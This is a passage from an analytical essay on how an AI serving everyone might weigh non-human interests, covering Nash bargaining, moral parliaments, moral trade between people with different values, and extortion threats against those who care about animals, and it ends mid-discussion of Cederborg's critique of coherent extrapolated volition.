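Compared with dividing resources in proportion to group size, the ninety people in the majority give up more than half of their resources but less than 6% of their utility, while the minority's causes get almost six times as much. The minority directs most of the resources because the majority would gain little from having more.

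### What happens if the talks fail

The 59% figure depends heavily on the assumption that everyone gets nothing without a deal. Other disagreement points give very different results, even with the same people and preferences.

| If the talks fail | Share for the minority's causes |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 59% |
| The majority gets 1% of the stock and the minority gets nothing | 32% |
| Half the stock is lost, and the rest goes to each side according to its numbers | 12% |
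| The whole stock goes to each side according to its numbers | 10% |
| The majority takes everything | 0% |

A satiable majority with a good fallback has little left to gain, but it does not give way easily, because Nash's method measures each party's gains from its fallback. The ninety's utility rises only slightly as their share of the stock goes from 45% to 90%, but that rise is all they can gain from an agreement, so it counts in full. The ten do well only when the ninety need a deal to get the things they want most.

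Much of the dispute is therefore about which disagreement point is right for an AI that serves everyone. If no group could build the system without the others, a fallback near zero might be reasonable. If a majority could simply vote to use it as they liked, the minority would have nothing to bargain with. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) starts from a fallback like the fourth row in a related setting, uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Each theory receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to how likely that person thinks it is to be right, and the theories are then treated as bargaining with each other. From a fallback like this, people gain only where they value different things, as in voluntary exchange. Parties may also try to make each other's fallback worse, which turns bargaining into an exchange of threats.

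### Who is satiable

The number 1,000,000 in the majority's utility function is an assumption about how easily people are satisfied. Replacing it with 1,000 lowers the minority's share from 59% to about 41%, and replacing it with 10 lowers it to about 21%. The minority's share also depends on the ninety sharing one pool that benefits them all. If they had to divide their part into ninety private shares, the minority's causes would get 49%.

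A few people with other linear preferences would make a bigger difference. Forethought points out that selfish desires can be linear too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Some people also want more than their rivals have, and no amount of resources can satisfy them all. Suppose ten of the ninety have linear preferences for something that does nothing for non-humans. The eighty who remain satiable then take about 24% of the stock and the two linear groups get 38% each, so the share for non-humans falls from 59% to 38%.

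The behaviour of very rich people is some evidence against satiation. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would yield at a 5% return. If their private wants were nearly met, one might expect them to give more. They may be saving to give later, though, and their fortunes are tiny compared with the resources of a civilisation that settles other galaxies.

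The ten's concern for animals must also grow in proportion to the number of animals, and as the discussion of indirect counting noted, it may not. If the ten are as satiable as the ninety, so that each gets most of what they want from the first few sanctuaries, their causes receive only about 11.5% of the resources. Most people who care about animals have never had to consider whether protecting a billion animals is a thousand times better than protecting a million.

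Finally, the ten must agree on one use. If five want to preserve wild habitats and five want to reduce suffering among wild animals, perhaps by altering those habitats, the majority's share stays at 41%, but each cause gets 29.5%. With ten incompatible causes, each would get 5.9%. The total for non-humans would be 59% in every case, but people who disagree about what is good for animals could see much of it as wasted or even harmful.

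### Bargaining early or late

These examples matter most if the stock of resources is vast. Forethought describes a future in which most people have fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the society it wants, and the smaller group could use all the other galaxies that humans can reach. Each side would then get nearly everything it wanted. No similar deal is possible over a cage ban in 2026, because people value many other uses of the money for new barns about as much.

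Forethought adds that the timing of a bargain can change who is satiable. Many people may strongly want a few things that modest resources would provide, and faintly want more of everything. If Nash bargaining took place now, those few things might give such people most of what they want. Once they were very rich, only the faint desire would remain, and it would be linear in resources.

A change to the earlier example shows this. If we add x to the utility of each of the ninety, they have a weak linear desire on top of their satiable one. If all hundred people bargain from nothing, the minority's causes get about 50%. If they instead wait until the ninety have enough to satisfy the strong desire, and then bargain over a new stock that the ninety want only in the weak, linear way, the minority's causes get 10% of that stock. The weakness of the desire doesn't help the ten, because multiplying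 someone's utilities by a constant leaves the Nash solution unchanged.

This suggests that people who care about non-humans should want to bargain early, before the majority is rich. But an early deal covers resources that don't exist yet, and the majority would have a reason to break it later. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, but the two sides might have to strike an early bargain before such AI exists.

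### Putting moral theories in a parliament

Some philosophers have applied similar ideas to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Nick Bostrom (2009) outlined a parliamentary model, in which each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. He called the model "a kind of metaphor" that seemed to get things roughly right. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed it into a fuller proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

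Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that includes pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that includes all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the clams, which the second and fourth theories allow. In the parliament, sixty of the hundred delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the clams, and none strongly oppose the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, but concede that the example isn't detailed enough to prove it.

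Delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This rule gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, and it can be applied to people as well as to theories. Suppose the ninety value the animals' present conditions at 1, reform at 0.95 and abolition at 0, while the ten value them at 0, 0.6 and 1. If everyone votes for their favourite, present conditions have a 90% chance of winning and abolition has a 10% chance, so the expected value is 0.9 for the ninety and 0.1 for the ten. If everyone votes for reform, they get 0.95 and 0.6, so both groups prefer that deal. An ordinary majority vote would have left conditions as they were.

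Newberry and Ord want to prevent an option with very little support from winning by luck, so they suggest that the delegates should believe the lottery is real while the option with the most votes actually wins. This works for imaginary delegates, but real people would notice that the lottery was fake. A parliament of people would have to either hold a real lottery, with a 10% chance of abolition whenever talks broke down, or lose the majority's reason to compromise.

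Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament with the Nash solution and weight each theory by its probability. When the method is applied to people instead of theories, each side is weighted by its number of people. In one of their examples, a donor is torn between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. If both theories are linear in money and the fallback is the worst outcome for each, the donor splits the money in proportion to the probabilities, as the ninety and the ten did in the linear case. They note that, awkwardly, tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner counts as equally good under this method, though few people who want to split their donations would accept that. With ninety people against ten, the coin would leave animals with a 90% chance of getting nothing.

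Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that the results depend on which decisions people bargain over together, and that this matters a great deal for a minority. Suppose each of the ten has 19 units at stake on protecting the animals and 1 on a new road, while each of the ninety has 1 on the animals and 19 on the road. If bargaining fails, each side gets its worst outcome. If the two groups bargain over each issue separately, the ten get a 10% chance of winning each. If they bargain over both together, the ten get protection for the animals, the ninety get their way on the road, and everyone has 19 of a possible 20 units. Their paper uses equal weights, but the joint deal is still the Nash solution with weights of 90 and 10.

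So whoever decides what goes into the package would have great power over the animals. Newberry and Ord face the same problem in their parliament. Deciding issues separately can lead to a set of results that everyone likes less than another possible set, but a single bargain over everything would be too complex to work out. The fallback is another difficulty. If the rule from the first section is the only issue, and things stay as they are when bargaining fails, each of the ninety would lose 1 unit from any deal that protects the animals, so they would refuse it.

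In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than one version of the main alternative, which adds up how good each option is according to each theory, weighted by that theory's probability. In the version published in 2024, they called it an open question which was better.

Concern for animals can disappear when people bargain with each other, even if it would be represented in each person's internal bargaining. If Kira gives a 10% probability to the view that all animals matter, that view gets ten of the hundred delegates in her internal parliament. In a population of a hundred people who think like Kira, every internal parliament would include those delegates. But if these people bargain with each other, each following only the theory they find most likely, nobody would represent the animals. An AI that asked people only for their settled values would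 therefore leave this concern out of the bargaining.

### Those with nothing to offer

In these examples, non-humans received resources only through people who wanted to help them. If one person in a hundred has a linear preference for helping non-humans and the other ninety-nine are satiable, about 12% of the stock goes to non-humans, compared with none if nobody wants to help them.

Contractarians think morality itself is a kind of bargain, made up of the rules people would agree to for mutual benefit. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational people would accept limits on their own behaviour because they gain when others accept the same limits. Gauthier used a different bargaining rule from Nash's, but the choice of rule doesn't affect who takes part. A hen can't offer to restrain herself in exchange for better treatment, so people have nothing to gain from including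 her in the agreement. Gauthier accepted that this excludes animals from such a morality, along with some severely disabled people.

Peter Carruthers reached a similar conclusion about animals with a different argument in *The Animals Issue* (1992). In the contractualism he defended, moral rules are those that rational agents could agree on, and animals are not rational agents. He still thought cruelty to animals was wrong, partly because it upsets people who care about them and partly because it shows a bad character. Both reasons give animals only indirect weight. Carruthers did want to protect babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities directly, and argued that leaving them out would make society unstable and could lead to abuse of others.

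The main dispute is about what an agreement can justify. A contractarian can say that people who never agreed to a duty have no reason to accept it. A critic can reply that bargaining power depends on what someone could withhold, which has nothing to do with how badly their life can go. Gauthier's critics worry most about cases involving humans, and Moret relies on the same worry in his argument about powerless humans. Carruthers's appeal to stability may justify protecting those humans, but only because of the effects on everyone else, which many people think is the wrong reason.

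Designers could use the Nash solution to settle disagreements without accepting contractarianism, but animals would get nothing unless someone represented them. Appointing a trustee to bargain for hens would not help much if the fallback, meaning the outcome when no deal is reached, were the present situation. The trustee would have nothing to trade, and farmers could refuse any deal that cost them money. Counting animals' interests directly in a bargain therefore requires someone to choose a fairer fallback for them, which bargaining theory can't provide. Digital minds may have bargaining power if they do work that people need and can refuse to do it.

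### Betting on who is right

Harsanyi's theorem fails when people hold different beliefs about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a replacement, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains it more fully.

Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 20 units of utility from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Both would rather have the robot give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green than have it cut the cake in half, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units instead of 20.

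Critch proved that if a machine's policy can't be improved for one party without making another worse off, by their own estimates, then the machine must judge each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed, so whoever predicts better gains influence. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

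Such a bet might suit disputes about sentience. Suppose the ninety start with a weight of 0.9 and the ten with 0.1, and both groups agree that a future test of some kind of digital mind would be informative. The ten think there is an 80% chance that the test will find signs of sentience, and the ninety think the chance is 10%.

| Result of the test | Weight of the ten | Weight of the ninety |
|---|---|---|
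| Before the test | 10% | 90% |
| Signs of sentience (0.1 × 0.8 against 0.9 × 0.1) | 47% | 53% |
| No signs (0.1 × 0.2 against 0.9 × 0.9) | 2% | 98% |

Both groups could accept this deal in advance, because the ten expect their weight to rise to about 38% and the ninety expect theirs to rise to about 93%. They can't both be right, and the deal is attractive only because they disagree. A minority that is confident about a fact could therefore gain a lot of influence without persuading anyone beforehand. A positive result might also change the ninety's own beliefs, and any of them who would care about a sentient machine would then want it protected.

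Such a bet requires the two sides to predict different observations, and they may not do so when they disagree about sentience. The ten and the ninety could agree completely about how a digital mind will behave, what it will say about its feelings and what its code looks like, and still disagree about whether it feels anything. Nothing the machine observed would then favour either side, so the weights would never change. Disputes about animals may be a little easier, since people sometimes disagree about observable things, such as whether injured fish will give up something they want to get pain relief.

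The shift in weight also affects everything the parties care about, and any prediction can cause it. If the ten are right about digital minds, their views on roads and taxes gain weight too. If they are worse than the ninety at forecasting harvests, the animals lose protection although nobody has learned anything about animals. Suppose the ten gave a 20% chance to a harvest that the ninety thought 60% likely. If that harvest comes, the ten's weight falls from 10% to under 4%.

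Critch lists several other limits. The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Real people might change their minds when they learn what others think, or lie about their beliefs to get better terms. The result doesn't set the starting weights, and a policy that serves only one party can also satisfy the theorem. It also doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal. Critch and Russell add that the parties must remain willing to keep the agreement after the bets are settled. In the example, the ninety would have to give the other ten almost half the control of the AI because of a test result that many of the ninety might still dispute.

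## Moral trade on behalf of non-humans

In the bargaining examples, people had to divide something that nobody owned yet. In a trade, each person already owns things and gives some up only if they prefer what they get in return. People who care about animals can therefore protect them through trade without winning a vote or changing anyone's mind, as long as they have something other people want.

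### Victoria and Paul

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer on modern farms, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. Paul enjoys many vegetarian dishes but usually eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fighting poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and they check in with each other once a year.

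Both are pleased with the deal. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the small sacrifice of giving up meat. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and wouldn't give 1% of her income for that cause alone, but the deal also roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. The trade leaves her concern for animals at full strength, whereas averaging the two friends' values would halve it, because Paul gives animals no weight. What Victoria pays depends on how much Paul minds giving up meat, and he minds only a little.

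Ord calls a deal like this *pure moral trade*, because both parties think the result is morally better. Other moral trades are *mixed*. If Victoria paid a neighbour to stop eating meat, the gain would be moral for her and financial for the neighbour. Many donations work this way, since a donor to an animal sanctuary is in effect paying its staff to do good that they would not otherwise do.

### Paying the ninety

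In the hundred-person example, a rule protecting the animals would leave each of the ninety indifferent people 1 unit worse off. The ten supporters could offer to make up that loss.

| | Supporters gain 12 each | Supporters gain 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Most that the ten would pay in total | 120 | 50 |
| Least that the ninety would accept in total | 90 | 90 |
| Result | 30 units left to share | 40 units short |

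In the first version, each supporter gives up 9 units and keeps a gain of 3, while each of the ninety receives 1 unit and is no worse off. A slightly larger transfer would give the ninety a reason to agree. In the second version, even if the ten gave away their entire gain, each of the ninety would receive only about 0.56 units, so no trade with the whole group is possible.

The ten need to gain more than 9 units each on average, the same threshold as for adding up everyone's preferences. But trade also compensates the people who lose, and nobody has to measure how strongly the supporters feel, because they show it by paying. What they can pay, however, depends on their wealth. If five of the ten had no money to spare, the other five would have to pay 18 units each to gain 12, and there would be no deal even though the ten cared just as much.

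Each supporter also has a reason to let the others pay, since the animals' protection would please all ten whoever paid for it. If one refuses, the other nine can pay 10 each and still gain 2, while the one who refused gains the full 12. If three refuse, the remaining seven would have to pay almost 13 each, more than the 12 they would gain, so they would give up. If the rule needs everyone's consent, any one of the ninety could also hold out for most of the spare 30 units.

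The ten could buy votes instead of paying everyone. If the community decides by majority, they need 41 more votes, which would cost 41 units, or 4.1 per supporter. Even supporters who gain only 5 units each could afford that. But the other 49 people would each lose 1 unit and get nothing in return, and the humans would still lose 40 units in total. This is one reason to be wary of letting people trade votes for money.

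A less objectionable option is to deal with people one at a time. Suppose the ten get a ninetieth of their total gain from each person who changes their diet. In the second version, each change is worth about 0.56 units to the ten together, so they can compensate anyone who would lose less than that, but not someone who would lose a whole unit. Real people vary a lot in how much they would miss meat, so some trades are probably possible even when a deal with everyone is not.

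Trade also seems much better suited to reforms that people barely notice than to ending meat eating. In *Pay other people to go vegetarian for you?* (2013), the blogger Jeff Kaufman estimated that he would go vegetarian for about $500 a year and vegan for perhaps $2,000. If all ninety asked for $500, each of the ten would have to pay $4,500 a year. Compensating the ninety for more expensive cage-free eggs, at the leaked EU estimate of €1.10 per person a year, would cost each of the ten about €10 a year. Kaufman also thought it would be much cheaper to persuade other people to become vegetarian than to pay him, so a supporter might do better to spend the money on persuasion.

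### Trusting the other side

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust, and he distinguishes two kinds. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other person is keeping the deal. A shopper can inspect apples before paying, but Victoria can't watch every meal Paul eats. Friends may simply believe each other, and others can ask for donation receipts and end the deal if they don't get them. Ord also suggests that each side deposit money it would forfeit if caught cheating. If Paul deposited $1,000 and Victoria had a 10% chance of catching him, eating meat in secret would cost him $100 on average.

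Ord notes that under most versions of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a person should break an unenforceable deal if doing so would not harm their reputation. If Victoria held such a view and was sure that Paul would never find out, she would send her 1% to an animal charity instead. People with strict rules against lying would make better trading partners.

*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other person would not have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have given up meat anyway, and Victoria might have increased her donations anyway. Contracts don't help with this, and even Paul may not know what he would have done. Suppose Victoria pays people $500 a year each to stop eating meat. Each person who stops because of the money costs her $625 if a fifth of them would have stopped anyway, and $2,500 if four fifths would have. The people who ask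 for the least are also likely to be those who were closest to stopping, so the cheapest deals may achieve the least. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between friends, or between people known for their honesty.

The possibility of payment can also make people behave worse. In Ord's example, someone who gives animals no moral value starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Kaufman's *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) suggests that in a busy market for vegetarianism, many people might eat meat only so that they could sell a promise to give it up. Kaufman compares this to a man who proposes to build an extra storey that would block his neighbour's sea view. If the man really wants the storey, but less than the neighbour wants the view, a payment leaves both better off. If he proposed it only to get the payment, it is extortion, and the neighbour can't easily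 tell which is the case.

Ord replies that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas but would be unlikely to make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they strongly believed were harmful. His argument depends on buyers noticing the harm. If a fund paid farmers to remove cages, it might take years to discover that some farmers had delayed removing theirs to qualify. The fund could pay only for cages built before it announced the scheme, but this would not stop farmers from delaying. And if buyers do notice and withdraw, the animals are no better off than before the trades began.

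### Deals that people have tried

The best-known moral trades involve votes. In the 2000 US presidential election, many supporters of the Green candidate Ralph Nader preferred the Democrat Al Gore to the Republican George W. Bush. A Nader supporter in a closely fought state could agree to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Gore gained a vote where it might matter, and Nader still got a vote towards the 5% national share that would qualify him for federal funding. Websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair matched thousands of people in 2000 and 2004. Some closed for fear of prosecution, but in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the US constitution protects honest swaps that involve no money.

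Another kind of deal redirects money that opponents would otherwise spend against each other. Ord imagines Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can make sense even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as well. Rebecca would then value $1,000 to each side as much as $500 to her side alone, so she should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her side.

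Repledge, a website set up before the 2012 US election, was meant to do this for political parties. If Republicans had pledged $100,000 and Democrats $80,000, the site would have sent $160,000 to charities and the remaining $20,000 to the Republicans. It never carried out a trade, and accounts of why differ. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the founder's legal questions, and presumes that unresolved legal problems closed the site. Pelc reports in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that the commission eventually approved the site, but the founder lacked the estimated $2 million needed to run it.

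The largest deals that have helped non-humans are probably between countries and conservation groups. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. There have been more than 140 such swaps since. Through the Amazon Fund, Norway and other donors pay for reduced deforestation in Brazil. Pelc regards both the swaps and the fund as moral trades, because the donors value the forest more, relative to money, than the people who could clear it do. Factual trust is less of a problem here than with diets, since satellite images show whether trees are still standing. But the donors may care about the climate or rare species rather than individual animals.

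Some donors have looked for projects that suit two moral views at once. Rowlett (2024), in *Moral Trade Proposal with 95-100% Surplus*, proposed that donors focused on animals and donors focused on the climate redirect $50,000 to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. He estimated that each side would get 95% to 100% more moral value from the money. Such a gain is possible if each side contributes $25,000 and rates the institute almost as highly as its own favourite charity, because $50,000 then goes to something it values instead of $25,000. The proposal shows how such a trade could work, but not that donors would agree to it.

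### Whether people would agree

Pelc tested how Americans feel about trades like Repledge's. In his first survey, 2,244 people imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting someone who was about to give $100 to the opposite cause. They could agree to both give the money to a charity instead. When the causes were political parties, 86.2% accepted the deal, and when they were groups for and against abortion rights, 73% did. He then surveyed 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, when feelings were likely to be strongest, and 83% still accepted. Among strong partisans, 78% accepted, compared with 88% of moderates.

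In the first survey, Pelc also asked people for their main reason to hesitate. A quarter said they didn't trust Taylor to keep the deal. About 16% thought people should not make deals over political or moral beliefs, and 8% thought they would be betraying their own beliefs. Pelc told some respondents that members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made them less willing to accept the deal.

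These results show that most people don't find the idea of moral trade repellent, but the money and the partner were imaginary. Nobody was asked to give up meat, which would take daily effort for years. The surveys also didn't measure counterfactual trust, because respondents were told that Taylor intended to donate to the other side.

They do offer slight evidence that animals are a good subject for trade. Pelc wanted charities that both sides could support, so he looked for issues on which Americans' views had little to do with their party. Animal welfare was one, and respondents in the first survey could choose an animal shelter as their charity. He argues that polarisation leaves less room for trade, because it ties every issue to the same division. If concern for farmed animals became associated with one party, people who have that concern would find fewer trading partners like Paul,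 who don't share it but don't oppose it.

Trade might also change what people value. Ord mentions Aristotle's view that people become compassionate by doing compassionate things, even if they start for other reasons. After some years without meat, Paul might come to care about animals and want to continue without Victoria's donations. There is little evidence for or against this. Pelc found that people who had just completed an imaginary trade were slightly more tolerant of the other party, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, another version of the study, Pelc is more hopeful and suggests that trading may itself reduce polarisation. But becoming more tolerant of opponents is very different from coming to share their concern for hens.

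### Trade in a very rich future

Forethought gives moral trade a much larger role. It thinks that even if most people never come to share the right values, a few might, perhaps only one in a million, and that they could get much of what they want by trading with everyone else. It considers this the most likely route to a "mostly-great future", one that achieves most of the value it could have, but thinks it would work only under the right conditions.

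A small group might get much of what it wants by paying people who care less about the outcome. A multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have the money. Forethought expects the same to hold for digital minds if improving their lives is cheap. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units a year and spends 500 of them on running digital workers, and that treating those workers well would add 1% to that cost. A minority that receives 1% of the economy's income could pay the extra 5 units with half of its income, and owners who didn't care either way would have no reason to refuse. If good treatment added 5%, the extra cost would be 25 units, more than the minority's entire income of 10.

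Groups could also trade because they want different things, as in Forethought's example of a majority that takes the Milky Way and leaves the other galaxies to a minority. Similarly, someone who cares equally about beings at any date could give early resources to someone who mainly wants to help people alive today, in exchange for a larger amount later.

Two groups could also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Suppose each group controls half the resources, and the shared society gives each group 90% of the value it would get if all the resources went to its own ideal. Each group then gets 90% of that value, instead of the 50% it would get by using its half alone.

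Advanced AI might remove some of the obstacles that Victoria and Paul face. Unbreakable contracts would deal with factual trust, and Forethought expects that AI delegates could search for deals that no human would have time to find. Counterfactual trust is harder, because an unbreakable contract can guarantee that an owner treats his digital workers well from now on but can't prove that he would otherwise have treated them badly.

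### When trade would not be enough

People can only trade what they already have, so a minority that cares about non-humans must start with some resources of its own. Its starting share matters most when others also have linear preferences, meaning they value each additional galaxy as much as the last. Two groups that want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes have little to offer each other unless one use of a galaxy happens to suit both. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific.

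Similar values can even make trade harder. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but serve different gods, and Claudia, who cares most about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common, but each could probably make a better deal with Claudia, because no act of worship serves both gods. The supporters in the bargaining example who disagreed about wild habitats would have the same problem.

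Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, perhaps 1 in 100 people with roughly linear preferences would be. The share is higher in that group because few people today want things on a cosmic scale for selfish reasons. But great wealth and AI advice could give many more people linear preferences, which would reduce the altruists' share. If the guess is right and the groups with linear preferences can't help each other, the altruists might end up directing about 1% of whatever those groups divide. That could still be an enormous amount, but it would be a small fraction of what the altruists could hope for, and some of them may not care about non-humans.

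Moral trade also requires power to be spread widely enough that the minority has some. Suppose ten people, drawn at random, end up controlling all resources. There is a 65% chance that at least one belongs to a minority that makes up 10% of the population, but less than a 10% chance if the minority makes up 1%. If the minority is one in a million, almost certainly none of the ten will belong to it. The people who take control of a society are also not a random sample, and might be less likely than average to care about non-humans.

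A majority can also forbid trades that a minority wants. Forethought warns that under majority rule people could ban things they don't particularly value but others value highly. A ban on sentient AI, which most Americans in the survey described earlier supported, would prevent digital minds from suffering, which many people with cosmopolitan concern would welcome. But it would also stop anyone from creating digital minds with good lives, however much they were willing to pay. People who care about animals can also lose resources to anyone who credibly threatens to hurt animals.

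### Beings that nobody trades for

A trade only has to satisfy the people who make it. Ord acknowledges that moral trade is not guaranteed to improve the world, because a deal can make things worse by the standards of people who took no part. Suppose climate campaigners pay people to give up beef, and those people eat chicken instead. Both sides are happy, but neither considered the chickens. A chicken provides far less meat than a cow, so many more animals may live and die on farms.

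Ord thinks losses like these are very unlikely to outweigh the gains if people of all views trade enough, because many deals also benefit outsiders. Paul's vegetarian diet spares fish as well as pigs, even if Victoria worried only about pigs. People who care about chickens could also pay the former beef eaters to eat beans instead. Even if everyone's moral views are mistaken, Ord thinks they probably at least cluster near the truth, so improving the world by people's own standards is more likely to help than to harm.

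This answer works better for some beings than for others because it requires somebody who cares about them and has enough money to act on that concern. Few people meet both conditions for chickens, and fewer do for bees. If everybody wrongly believed that a kind of digital mind was unconscious, nobody would pay for its welfare, however well the market worked. Moral views clustering near the truth also doesn't help beings to which those views give too little weight. On the moral circle scale described earlier, chickens, fish and bees scored below the level that means minimal concern.

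Someone could give a trustee money to trade on the animals' behalf. In the second version of the hundred-person example, the ten supporters are 40 units short of what the ninety would accept, so a trustee with 40 units could complete the deal. But if the community raised that money with an equal tax, each of the ninety would pay 0.4 units and end up worse off, so they would not agree to it. The money would have to come from people who already care about the animals, or from a decision that the animals are owed something even if no one wants to pay for it.

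## Threats against those who care

Someone who is indifferent to animals can demand concessions from people who care about them, either in exchange for treating the animals well or by threatening to treat them worse. Indifference makes the threat easy to carry out, because cruelty takes only effort, and it also means that the same threat would not work against the person making it.

Some American horse traders already work roughly this way. ASPCA's *The Truth About Kill Pen Bail-Outs* describes buyers who acquire horses, then announce that each will go to slaughter on a certain date unless somebody pays "bail". According to Modern Farmer's *Kill Pen Scammers are Preying on Horse Lovers* (2023), the American Horse Council also uses the word "ransom" for these schemes, and says the people running them work with feedlot operators who buy the horses at low market prices. Some rescued horses arrive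 with salmonella or other diseases after sellers described them as young and healthy.

### Telling a threat from an offer

Turning down a threat leaves you worse off than if nobody had made it, while turning down an offer does not. When Victoria offered to give to poverty charities if Paul stopped eating meat, a refusal would have left both of them where they were. Forethought contrasts this kind of trade with a case in which Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he doesn't value. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

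Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, and people disagree about baselines. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1969 that one can compare a proposal with what would otherwise happen or with what morally ought to happen. Suppose a farmer who has always caged his hens asks for money to stop. This is an offer compared with what he would do anyway, but it looks like a demand for ransom to someone who thinks the hens have a right not to be caged.

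The horse trade has both problems. If a trader would have sent the horse to slaughter anyway, paying the bail saves her. If he bought her only to advertise her for bail, she is in the pen because people are willing to pay. Like the neighbour with the sea view, the person paying can't easily tell which is true.

### What a threat does to a bargain

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing one unit of resources, have equal weight, and both value resources linearly. If both get nothing when they fail to agree, the Nash bargaining solution gives each of them half.

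Suppose Alice can credibly make failure to agree worse for Bob by an amount d, on a scale where all the resources are worth 1 to him. If she takes a share x, she gains x. Bob gains (1 − x) + d, because an agreement also spares him the harm. The product x(1 − x + d) is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives x = (1 + d)/2.

| Harm to Bob if talks fail (d) | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|
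| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 0% |

At d = 0.5, Alice and Bob each gain 0.75 compared with what they would get if bargaining failed, so the split is even by Nash's measure. But Alice ends up with three times as much as Bob, without having to hurt any animals.

If carrying out the threat would hurt Alice by c, her share becomes (1 + d − c)/2, so her share depends on how much more the threat would hurt Bob than her. In 1953, Nash extended his theory to let each party choose a threat before bargaining. Bob could threaten Alice too, but he would need to find something she cares about, and he might think it wrong to destroy it. Forethought notes that people with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

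Bob is most exposed if he minds harm to animals far more than he values the good he could do with his share.

Small groups are easier to extort. When the ninety indifferent people and the ten supporters all have linear preferences, the ninety's share is 0.9 × (1 + d). A threat of d = 0.1 cuts the ten's share from 10% to 1%, and a threat of about 0.11 leaves them nothing. Threats achieve less when the ninety are satiable, because they have little use for more resources. In the earlier example where the ten directed 59% of the resources, a threat of d = 0.5 lowers their share to about 40%.

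### People who want the harm itself

Alice wants the resources, and the animals are only her means of getting them. Thomas Cederborg has studied people who want others to suffer for its own sake. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023), he considers a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that settles disagreements in an imaginary parliament of the kind Newberry and Ord describe. His argument has four premises:

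1. Each person has a delegate in the parliament who represents them perfectly.
2. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery would settle the result, so even an option with very few votes seems to have some chance of winning.
3. A tiny group of fanatics sincerely wants everyone else to suffer as much as possible. They would give up a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
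4. Most other people would rather accept the lesser punishment than face a small chance of the maximum.

Most delegates therefore vote for the lesser punishment, since only this stops the fanatics' delegates from voting for the maximum. The lesser punishment can be extremely bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a million billion minds for each victim, designs them so that the victim will care about them as much as possible, and then torments them because the victim cares.

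*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) argues that the worse the harm someone wants to inflict on everyone, the more they can demand in return for not voting for it. The parliament therefore gives the most influence to the people who want to do the most harm.

Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, accepted this argument in a 2023 note and gave a numerical version. Suppose 1% of people would create a Hell for everyone else if they could, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If the other 99% would all create a Heaven worth 1 unit to each person, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would do better to let the 1% use every resource for something harmless and worthless. The result depends on how bad Hell is:

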